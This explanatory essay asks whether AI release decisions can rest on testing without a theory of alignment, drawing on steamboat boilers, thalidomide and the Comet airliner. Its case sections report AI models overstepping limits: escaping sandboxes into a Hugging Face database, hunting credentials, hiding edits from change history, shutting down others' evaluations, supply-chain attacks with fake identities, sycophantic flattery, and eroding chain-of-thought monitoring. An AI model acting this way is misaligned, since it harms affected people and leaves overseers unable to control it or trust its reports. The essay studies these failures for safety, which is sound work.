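# Can decisions to release AI models rest on testing, or do they need a theory of alignment?

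## What is decided when a model is released, and what would a theory of alignment be?

In a release decision, an AI developer or a regulator decides whether to let more people or systems use an AI model. Developers base this decision mainly on tests of the model. Suppose a company has built a new coding agent, a language model that can open a customer's files, edit them, run programs and report back when the job is finished. The agent has passed all its tests. It solved the programming problems, did too poorly on the hacking exercises to count as dangerous, and in a thousand trial jobs never touched a file the testers had told it to leave alone. The company must now decide whether to release it to waiting customers, who will give it live databases, passwords and jobs that nobody at the company has thought of.

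The thousand trial jobs are only a sample, and the customers' jobs will differ from them in ways that nobody can list in advance. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, accepts in *How we measure alignment* that it cannot put a model in every possible environment, so it relies on proxies, meaning tests and observations in more limited settings. OpenAI calls how well these carry over to unfamiliar situations "a central research question". Researchers use the term generalisation for how behaviour that a model learned in training extends to new situations.

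An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its developers and users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. A theory of alignment would be a general account, tested or proved, that predicts from a model's training or internal workings how it will behave in situations where nobody has yet observed it. No accepted theory of this kind exists, so the company must decide how far to trust its test results.

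### The stages of release

Public release is the last of several steps, and the company makes a decision at each. During training, it adjusts the model's parameters, first on large amounts of text and code and then often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. A coding agent already runs programs at this stage, usually in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside. The next step is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff and systems start using the model for real work. The company may then release the model to selected customers before releasing it to the public. For example, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on 17 November 2026 and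 began to put a version of Sol into ChatGPT six days later.

Both the risks and the protections change from step to step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that same week, describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and defences against misuse and misalignment at scale once outsiders have access. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported from the same document, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, that OpenAI's employees can connect an internally deployed model to the wider internet, to the messaging service Slack, and to the company's code and infrastructure. From that point OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring. If the coding agent is inclined to take shortcuts with passwords, the first ones it can reach are its developer's own.

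Several models did harm in 2026 before the public had any access to them. In July, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without their guardrails and a more capable unreleased model escaped an isolated test environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* adds that the database held answers to the test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar break-ins during testing that year by models from Anthropic (break-ins at three organisations, found when staff reviewed 141,000 test runs), Google (three companies) and Meta (one).

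A model used inside a company could also sabotage research in small ways that are hard to catch, because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's internal code, and Transformer points out that a model in that position could bury inconvenient results or steer researchers towards dead ends. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders have little oversight of such uses. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Anthropic has since announced that it will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing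 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

For these reasons, the decision to let staff use a model is also a release decision. The law may already treat it as one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, concludes that in most cases the legal term "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also supports this view, since it requires safeguards during development for models that reach its highest capability threshold, whatever the plans for deployment. The company in the example therefore made its first release decision when it let its own engineers use the agent.

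### What the tests measure

An evaluation is a structured test of a model that yields a score or a finding. Two kinds matter here, those that test what a model can do and those that test what it is inclined to do.

A capability evaluation measures the best a model can do on a task. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes one in which testers asked a coding model questions about virology. They did so because a model trained on a great deal of text may be able to help someone make a pathogen, whatever its developer built it for. On one of the tests, human experts answered 22 per cent of the questions correctly, the coding model did about as well, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reached about 41 per cent.

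An alignment evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has the chance to misbehave. Testers might give the coding agent a job, deny it access to a server it seems to need, and watch whether it reports the obstacle or works around the denial. OpenAI runs fixed sets of tasks to test whether agents bypass explicit denials and whether they conceal from users the obstacles that stopped them. A good capability result cannot replace a good alignment result, because *PropensityBench* (2025), which tested models under operational pressure, found that general capability is largely independent of the tendency to behave safely. It also found that models often avoided a risky action only when the signs of harm were explicit, which is a problem for developers because customers will seldom label a dangerous step as dangerous.

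Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or AI systems, for inputs or situations that make a model fail. Red-teamers change their approach when an attack fails, whereas a fixed evaluation gives every model the same tasks. They try misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Before launching GPT-4o, an earlier model, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red-teamers access to successive versions over several months. Together they spoke 45 languages, according to a company statement in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. OpenAI now also uses AI agents to search for failures. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and removing validation checks that blocked their progress, both of which a coding agent has many opportunities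 to do.

One AI system gave instructions for building bombs whenever a user asked in Morse code, and people discovered this only after its release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which reports the case, concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

### Three arguments for release

Test results do not settle a release decision by themselves. Someone has to argue from them to the claim that release is acceptable. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorted the available arguments into types, and nearly all later work uses the same names. (A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.)

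The inability argument is that the model cannot do the harm. Low scores on hacking exercises, for example, are the evidence that the coding agent could not break into a bank even if a criminal told it to. The control argument is that the model might be able to do harm, but safeguards would stop it. The agent works in a sandbox with limited permissions, and a second system watches what it does. To test this, red-teamers assume that the agent is hostile, plan attacks on its behalf and see whether the safeguards hold. The trustworthiness argument is that the model would not try to do harm, even though it could and perhaps could also defeat the safeguards. *Safety Cases* also includes deference, in which credible AI advisers vouch for the system, but somebody must then show that the advisers are trustworthy.

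A developer can mix these, for example by relying on inability for biological weapons, control for customers' databases, and trustworthiness for the small choices that no monitor will check.

For some years, the main argument for releasing a model was that it was unable to do serious harm. According to Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developers implicitly treated low benchmark scores as grounds for release. That argument weakens as scores rise. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example of Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests released in July 2024. By September of that year, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 per cent on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, against about 79 per cent for human experts with internet access. A high score removes the simplest reason for thinking a model safe, though it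 does not prove that the model is dangerous. After July 2026, nobody could argue that the most capable models are unable to hack a company, because a group of them had done it.

The control argument holds up to a higher level of capability, but it also has a limit. It assumes that red-teamers can devise attacks at least as good as any the model could devise. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), an analysis of how a model might manipulate the staff who oversee it, argues that this assumption becomes hard to justify once the model is about as capable as a human expert. Safety cases for sufficiently advanced systems will then have to rest on trustworthiness. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than their overseers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

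So the weight shifts towards the claim with the least settled methods behind it. In 2024 *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) described inability arguments as relatively well established and found no established methods for supporting the others. Work on trustworthiness has moved since then. In November 2026 OpenAI let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examine whether its models could covertly work against the company's intentions. The assessment, which the blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes, breaks the question into four claims:

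- training did not reward subversion;
- strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring subversion out;
- the models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Suppose Apollo's staff confirmed all four for the coding agent. They would have good evidence about how the company trained it and how it has behaved so far. But a customer wants to know what the agent will do next month with a database it has never worked with, and predicting that from this evidence requires some theory of how such models generalise.

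### Four meanings of "theory"

People who say that release needs a theory, or does not, may have quite different things in mind.

The most demanding kind of theory is a proof of safety, which shows mathematically that the agent, under stated conditions, will never do some precisely defined harmful thing, such as write to a file outside its assigned folder. Where those conditions held, there would be almost no need to test for that harm.

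A predictive account of generalisation is a less demanding goal. It would resemble the theory engineers use to calculate how much load a new bridge will bear. It could deal in probabilities and be wrong at a known rate, but the company could use it to predict, from how it trained the agent, how the agent is likely to act in unfamiliar jobs. Something like it exists for one narrow quantity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers track perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). He links the successive abilities of OpenAI's models to falls in this number. Yet by his own account, summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. He expects more abilities to appear when the logarithm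 of perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them. This work concerns what models can do, and a theory of alignment would also have to predict what they are inclined to do.

"Theory" can also mean an understanding of one model's internals. Researchers would examine the computations inside the agent and work out, for example, what makes it use or leave alone a password it comes across. Evidence from a model's internal computations, as opposed to its outputs, is called white-box evidence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. Even a thorough understanding of this kind might apply only to this agent, and the company would then have to start again with the next one.

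In its most modest sense, a theory of alignment is the set of stated assumptions needed to draw conclusions about later use from a test result. A program that only stored the correct answers to an exam would pass it but could do nothing else. A program that recognised the thousand trial jobs could also pass by behaving perfectly on those, whatever it did on all others. Nobody at the company believes that the agent is either of these, but its outputs on the trial jobs fit both, so the reason for dismissing them has to come from beliefs about how training works and what it tends to produce. The company also assumes that customers' jobs resemble the trial jobs in the respects that matter. These beliefs usually go unwritten, but writing them down lets others dispute them and sometimes check them.

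Whether release can rest on testing depends on what "theory of alignment" means. If it means a proof, developers have released every large language model so far without one, and a rule requiring one would have blocked every release. If it means only a set of assumptions, no release has ever rested on testing alone, and the useful question is whether the assumptions are sound. An account that predicts a model's behavior and an understanding of its internals fall between these extremes. Both are matters of degree, and people can reasonably disagree about how much of either a developer needs before it releases a coding agent that will work on other people's systems.

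There are three main positions in the debate. The first is that thorough evaluation, layered safeguards and close monitoring can make the risk of release acceptably small without a general theory. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, comes close to this view when he says the solution to the risks of internal deployment lies in "careful measurement and monitoring, an engineering mentality, and transparency". Thezvi, who criticises Amodei's version in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls it a belief in "operational excellence". The second position is that nobody should release a model capable of grave harm, or in some versions even train one, until a theory can predict its behaviour in situations where no one has tested it. The third is that tests count only as part of an argument that states its assumptions. The company would have to explain in writing why a model's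 good behaviour in a thousand trial jobs is evidence of how it will behave in the next one.

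## Why do developers rest release on testing, and does the history of engineering support them?

Developers base release decisions on testing partly because they have no accepted theory of alignment to use instead. They also argue that people who theorise about AI without data tend to go wrong, and that each new model resembles the one before it, so experience with one model is the best guide to the safety of the next.

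Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the first part of this argument. There are too many possible AI systems, ways they could fail and ways to prevent those failures for anyone to work through by reasoning alone. Researchers who try may worry about problems that never arise and overlook large ones that do. Anthropic's example is machine learning itself, where researchers long assumed, on theoretical grounds, that neural networks might get stuck in local minima. These are parameter settings that every small change makes worse, although far better settings exist elsewhere, yet networks learned anyway. The field was, however, surprised by adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly in ways that make a network misread them.

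The history of science more broadly also supports relying on testing. In astronomy before the telescope, and in much of medicine until the twentieth century, rival schools developed their doctrines for generations but settled very little, however intelligent their members, because they had no reliable way to collect new evidence. Small doubts compound in a long chain of reasoning. If each of twenty independent steps has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 36 per cent. An experiment halfway along can expose a bad step before anyone builds on it.

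This is a good reason to experiment on models, and a theory of alignment will probably have to come from such experiments. But a laboratory can study a model for years without releasing it, so the need for experiments does not yet justify release.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that developers can learn to make AI safer by releasing it. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the work people do, to arrive suddenly, with toy systems turning into world-changing ones. If so, nobody could learn much from today's systems, and it would make sense to treat them with more caution than their power seems to call for. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and therefore practises iterative deployment,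 releasing successive models and using experience with each to make the next one safer. On this view, OpenAI writes, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". Customers will give the coding agent jobs that no tester thought of, and the company can learn from what happens.

OpenAI is cautious about assuming "alignment by default" from current training methods, and calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also expects that some future models may be too risky to release in the usual way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants theory to come first, has published a critical reply.

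### How much continuity the argument needs

The argument assumes that models change gradually. Suppose four versions of the coding agent behaved well with customers' databases. That record is good evidence about the fifth version if the fifth is only somewhat better than the fourth. But the fifth might be the first that can hide its mistakes from the people checking its work. The earlier versions would then differ from it in the respect that matters most.

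*Continuity Assumptions*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, traces many disagreements about AI safety to this premise. Kulveit contrasts a graph that jumps with one that only becomes very steep. If the graph is only steep, there are always intermediate systems, such as models that try to deceive people but are bad at it. Developers can run tripwires, which are tests that tempt a model to deceive, throughout training. A model that is bad at deception will trip some of them, and the developers can stop and study it. If the graph jumps, the first model that tries to deceive them may already be good enough to get past every tripwire.

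Continuity alone does not guarantee this, because it means only that a small enough step produces a small change, without specifying how small the step must be. A developer also needs a limit on how steeply risk rises with capability. If risk rises by at most *L* for each unit of added capability, a new model that is *s* units more capable adds at most *L* × *s* to the risk. The developer can keep *s* small by releasing in smaller steps, but it can estimate *L* only from models it has already built. That estimate will be too low if risk rises more steeply in more capable models. The case for testing therefore includes a prediction about untested models, the kind a theory is meant to make.

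Readers of the essay raised related objections. One pointed out that developers do not build every model along the curve, and that GPT-2 to GPT-3 was a single step. Another imagined a new training method that took a model from the level of a preschool child to far beyond human ability in 24 hours. Capability would rise continuously, but nobody would have time to learn from the intermediate systems. Kulveit answered that developers with sensible oversight would notice and halt training at roughly human level. A third reader replied that a misaligned model might pretend to stop improving at that level until it was much stronger.

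The pace of research matters for the same reason. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. If faster research also shortens the time between models, developers will have less experience with each model when they judge the next.

In 2023, Anthropic acknowledged that it might draw the wrong conclusions from experience. It described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already largely sufficient for alignment. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but enough scientific work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic warned that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. If its research went well, it expected to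 produce models that appeared aligned even on very hard tests, and it accepted that this result would fit both the best scenarios and some of the worst. A developer could not find out which scenario it was in by passing more tests of the same kinds. Anthropic hoped that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a neural network, would eventually make this possible.

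### Testing because there is no theory

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist made a franker case for testing. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation and are unlikely to develop one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. He concludes that the ability to check alignment techniques by experiment is, for now, arguably even more important than the techniques themselves.

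OpenAI's main bet has been on reading a model's chain of thought, the written steps a reasoning model works through before it answers. OpenAI rewards the model for the outcome and tries not to reward or penalise the steps, so that training puts no direct pressure on the model to keep bad intentions out of them. Researchers can then read the steps to see how the model applies its training in new situations. Models can apply it unevenly. In the Hugging Face break-in, Pachocki notes, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people while they broke other limits.

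This check is becoming less reliable, according to OpenAI's evaluations. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning separate from what it supervises. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and newer ones can do more without writing it out. Pachocki thinks researchers may find remedies, perhaps by adding monitors that read the network's internal activity. But he expects progress in AI to be increasingly limited by the level of confidence in monitoring.

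Both sides of the debate can quote this essay. It gives developers without a theory a good reason to focus on testing, but tests can be the best evidence available and still be too weak for the decision. Pachocki does not claim that they are strong enough. He wants developers to scale up their models only as far as their confidence in safety allows, under widely required standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He thinks no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He also sees a drawback to waiting, because people will need capable models to defend computer systems against other AI. Overall, he concedes the limits of testing more than he defends relying on it. Testing justifies going ahead only while the tests remain informative, and he reports that one of the most important is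 becoming less informative.

### Steam engines and boilers

Engineers have often built things they could not explain, and the steam engine is the usual example. Leveson (1994), in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, compared it with software that controls dangerous systems. Thomas Newcomen had a working engine in 1712, and James Watt greatly improved its efficiency in the 1760s. Yet in the 1820s the French engineer Carnot, in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, still found the theory of the engine "very little understood" and attempts to improve it "directed almost by chance". He wanted a theory of heat engines in which every case is foreseen, as mechanics already provided for waterwheels. His book founded thermodynamics, according to Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*. But as *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of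 Steam* (2023) recounts, the theory of heat and the engineers' trial and error remained separate until the 1850s.

People built and improved steam engines for well over a century before Carnot published a theory of them. This supports the case for testing less than it seems to, because his theory concerns how much work an engine can get out of heat and does not predict when a boiler will burst. The record of American steamboats is better evidence about safety.

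Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, cite an estimate that steamboat boiler explosions killed some 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. They found that the explosion rate on the western rivers fell by about nine-tenths between 1825 and 1852, from 0.080 to 0.008 per million person-miles (one person carried one mile). Much of the improvement probably came from small changes by boilermakers and mechanics, such as the "doctor" pump, which kept feeding water to the boiler while the boat stood at a dock, where most explosions happened. Boatmen knew that explosions tended to happen when the boiler water was low long before they knew why.

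But traffic grew about fortyfold over the same years. By these figures, deaths on the western rivers rose from about 30 in 1825 to nearly 240 in 1852, even as each mile became safer. A correspondent of Scientific American remembered disasters before 1852 as "constantly on the increase". A coding agent's serious mistakes could also increase in total if each version makes fewer per job but does many more jobs.

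Experiments helped too, partly by disproving bad theories. In 1830 the US Treasury offered the Franklin Institute, a society for the mechanical arts in Philadelphia, money to research the explosions. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes how the researchers built one small boiler of glass and another of iron, and burst boilers in an abandoned quarry. They found that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, though one reputable engineer had held that the water turned at once into explosive steam. They also found that a slow rise in pressure was just as deadly as a sudden one, though Western steamboat men believed that only a sudden rise could burst a boiler. This knowledge spread slowly. The Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and Langlois and colleagues date wider understanding to 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued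 10,000 copies of a report that included long extracts from it.

A law of 1852 then required inspectors to test each passenger boat's boilers every year with water at one and a half times the working pressure. In 1853 there were 0.0022 explosions per million person-miles, compared with about 0.0095 if the earlier trend had continued. The gap narrowed by 1860, and other changes may have contributed to it, but Langlois and colleagues think the law, and the pressure test in particular, probably made a real difference. The inspectors did not need thermodynamics to run the test, but they had to assume that a boiler that had just held the higher pressure would hold its working pressure for another year. The explosions that still occurred show that this assumption was only roughly true.

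### Drugs, an airliner and a bomb

Medicine is a stronger precedent for release without a theory. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it works. Regulators want controlled trials, in which some patients get the drug and others do not, but do not insist on an explanation.

Thalidomide shows what tests on the wrong subjects can miss. A West German company sold it as a sedative from 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. The company had not properly tested the drug's effects on the unborn. By the time it withdrew thalidomide in November 1961, the drug had harmed an estimated 10,000 or more babies, many of whom were born with shortened or missing limbs. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market because she found the evidence of its safety too thin, though she had no theory of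 how it damaged a fetus. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, under strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. Researchers did not identify the protein through which it does its damage until 2010, so once doctors knew of the danger, they could prevent the harm before anyone understood how the drug caused it.

Drug trial results stay relevant because a pill keeps the same formula for decades and patients' bodies work much as they did during the trial. AI developers lack this advantage, since they may replace a model within months and the successor may have new abilities. Even with drugs, testing failed when the patients differed from the test subjects in one important way.

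OpenAI takes its practice of layering safeguards from aerospace, among other fields. Aircraft engineers have both good theories of stress and a long habit of testing. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, benefited from both. It entered service in May 1952, according to the Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks*. Its designers aimed for a safe life of 10,000 pressure cycles, each equivalent to one flight, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*. In de Havilland's fatigue test, a cabin section lasted about 18,000 cycles. But one Comet broke up near Elba in January 1954 after 1,290 flights, and another near Naples in April after only 900. The crashes killed 35 and 21 people, according to BBC News' *'Metal fatigue' caused Comet crashes*.

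The engineers knew about fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads, but the history of their test specimen misled them. They had already loaded that cabin section to about twice the normal pressure to check its strength. The overload slightly stretched the metal where the stress was highest, such as at the corners of windows. When the pressure was released, the surrounding metal squeezed those places, and cracks grow more slowly in metal under compression. The strength test had therefore made the specimen more resistant to fatigue than the aircraft that carried passengers, none of which had gone through such a test.

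Investigators put another Comet, which had made 1,230 flights, into a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure until the cabin failed after 1,830 more cycles. That was equivalent to about 9,000 flying hours, whereas the aircraft lost near Naples had flown for about 2,700, according to *Comet Inquiry*, a newspaper report from November 1954. The test therefore overstated how long the weakest aircraft would last, even though it found the fault. An expert quoted in the Press's *Return of Comets* (1954) proposed testing about six identical specimens of each vulnerable part. British regulators later required fatigue tests on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests, Aerossurance notes.

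Better tests solved the problem, as supporters of testing can fairly point out. But the original error was assuming that the specimen represented the aircraft in service, and no number of further cycles on the same specimen would have exposed it. That assumption is a theory, though a very modest one, like the belief that the coding agent's trial jobs resemble its customers' jobs.

The theory behind the hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo was good but left something out. On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded the bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected about 6 megatons, the force of 6 million tons of TNT, and got about 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on the lighter form, lithium-6, to produce tritium, a kind of hydrogen that fuses readily, and treated the heavier lithium-7 as almost inert. But the very fast neutrons in the explosion broke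 up lithium-7 as well, which produced more tritium and a much larger blast. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died within months.

No theory of AI models is nearly as good as the nuclear physics of 1954, so the Bravo test is a reason not to trust a theory that experiments have not checked at the relevant scale. It is an equally good reason not to rely on learning from full-scale trials, because the trial that revealed the mistake also did the harm.

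### When engineers can learn from failure

In these cases, the kind of failure engineers faced mattered more than whether they had a theory. They learned well when failures were bounded, visible and repeatable. A bursting boiler could kill most of the people on a boat, but the damage was local. Everyone knew it had happened, and engineers could collect the cases, as Marten, an insurer's engineer, did in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872). The Franklin Institute could also burst another boiler to find out why boilers exploded.

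Where one of these conditions was missing, people learned late or only after great harm. Thalidomide's damage went unseen for months, and doctors then had to connect the birth defects with a sedative. The Comet's crashes were obvious, but their cause was not. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* lists an earlier break-up, near Calcutta in May 1953, that killed 43 people. Investigators attributed it to storm gusts or the pilot's handling. They settled on fatigue only after the later crashes, when they could reproduce the failure in a tank. At Bikini, the blast was visible and the physics repeatable, but the explosion was larger than its designers had planned for.

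Many of the coding agent's likely failures, like boiler explosions, are easy to notice and can be reproduced. If the agent deletes a customer's database, the customer will probably notice at once, and the developer can run the same job hundreds of times to find out why, whereas the Franklin Institute had to destroy a boiler each time. For such failures, the history of engineering supports releasing the agent based on tests and then closely studying what goes wrong. It also suggests starting with few customers, since every copy of the agent has the same flaw on the day of release.

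An agent that left subtle security weaknesses in the code it wrote would be more like thalidomide. The harm might appear a year later in someone else's system, with nothing to connect it to the agent, and the developer would have counted those jobs as successes. Iterative deployment would then falsely reassure the developer. If a model could permanently escape its developer's control or help someone start a pandemic, the first failure might do more damage than later improvements could repair.

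Developers can make AI failures somewhat more like boiler failures by limiting the damage they do. OpenAI suggests that it may confine a risky model to a restricted environment, offer it only to trusted users, or release tools the model has made without releasing the model itself. These measures work only if the restrictions hold, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that they can fail.

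## How well have pre-release tests predicted what models did later?

There are only a few cases in which the public knows both what a developer's tests showed and something of what the model did later. Historians can judge the steamboat law of 1852 by comparing the number of explosions before and after it, but nobody keeps such a count for AI models.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. A week later, the company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had scored well in offline evaluations, which staff run before users see a model. It had also done well in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users who tried the new version with those of other users. OpenAI went ahead with the release even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

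The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. None of the evaluations behind the launch had measured sycophancy. The company had also started to reward the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and it concluded that this and other changes had weakened the signal that used to keep sycophancy in check. The A/B test could not have exposed the problem, because people who enjoy flattery give a flattering model good marks. The vague unease of a few testers was a better predictor of the outcome than the scores.

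### Claude Mythos Preview

Early in 2026 Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, a model far more capable than its predecessors. For the first time, Anthropic kept a model out of its staff's coding tools until a team had tested the model's alignment. The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's public account of the model and its tests, describes a 24-hour window in which the team ran about a dozen kinds of test. They put the model through simulated scenarios, replayed a week of real requests from the company's programmers, and tried to get it to steal its own parameters, which it refused to do even under pressure. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, and staff began using the model on 24 February.

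Internal use then revealed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. Some versions searched a computer's memory for passwords and access keys that nobody had given them. One posted an internal user's code on a public web page against that user's wishes. Another was asked to stop a single evaluation, but it shut down similar ones belonging to every other user. In one case the model found a way to edit files without permission and then kept its edits out of the change history. Anthropic writes that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first let staff use these versions.

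Anthropic later worked out why the 24-hour test had missed all this. The AI system that ran the simulated scenarios could not convincingly fake very long working sessions, the kind that worried Anthropic most. Monitoring also found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses, so testers would have needed a great many transcripts to see any. A small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of work that the whole staff would give the model, and the short deadline led them to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

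Anthropic did have one warning. Staff monitoring the model's training had seen it take loosely similar shortcuts to earn a high score. This worried them, but they could not tell how the habit would carry over to real use because they lacked a theory of generalisation.

The tests were right on one point, since every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used seemed less inclined to misbehave than the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic still believes that the model probably poses a greater alignment risk than any it had released before, because people give a more capable model harder work and watch it less, and its mistakes do more damage. A score for how often a model misbehaves doesn't account for how people use and supervise it or how much damage its mistakes do.

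### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their capabilities, and the company learned something about their inclinations. More than 1,000 agents took part, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. They had been working on ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises, and the incident centered on its hardest problems. Earlier assessments had not led OpenAI to guard against what the agents did. It later introduced strict controls on training and evaluation to address vulnerabilities the break-in had exposed.

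OpenAI also built a test for the behaviour, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Staff took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby computer system that the model had no legitimate reason to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, set to reason for as long as possible, mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 per cent of runs. In 43 per cent of a sample of its runs, the model speculated in its written reasoning about whether other agents were present and how to contact them. OpenAI chose the problems to be as tempting as possible and switched off its usual safeguards, so these rates do not describe everyday use. But they show that the tendency was neither rare nor subtle, so an evaluation could have caught it before July if anyone had thought to build one.

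### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) called the model "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". Astra never attacked the planted system. It also did much better than Sol on a computer-use test in which agents used realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. Sol caused a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8 per cent of cases and Astra in 3.4 per cent.

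Those figures are for the models without OpenAI's confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions about when an agent must stop and ask the user for approval. With the policy, which users get by default, the rate fell from 8.0 per cent for Sol to 3.0 per cent for Astra. That is still a large improvement, but the rate fell by a factor of 2.7, compared with 5.5 without the policy.

OpenAI also tried to forecast Astra's behaviour directly. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra and Sol each redo that step while another AI system imitated the files and tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's, but it flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials. The imitation was fairly good. A model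 asked to pick the real record from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from a perfect imitation. OpenAI treats the results as a sign of the risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety among customers, whose work is different.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got a contrasting result when it gave models difficult simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra carried out a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) in 29.2 per cent of runs, Eastern Eye reports. Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of runs. Astra sometimes invented fake identities to deceive the software's developers. Its behaviour depended heavily on the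 wording of the task. In one comparison that OpenAI published, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

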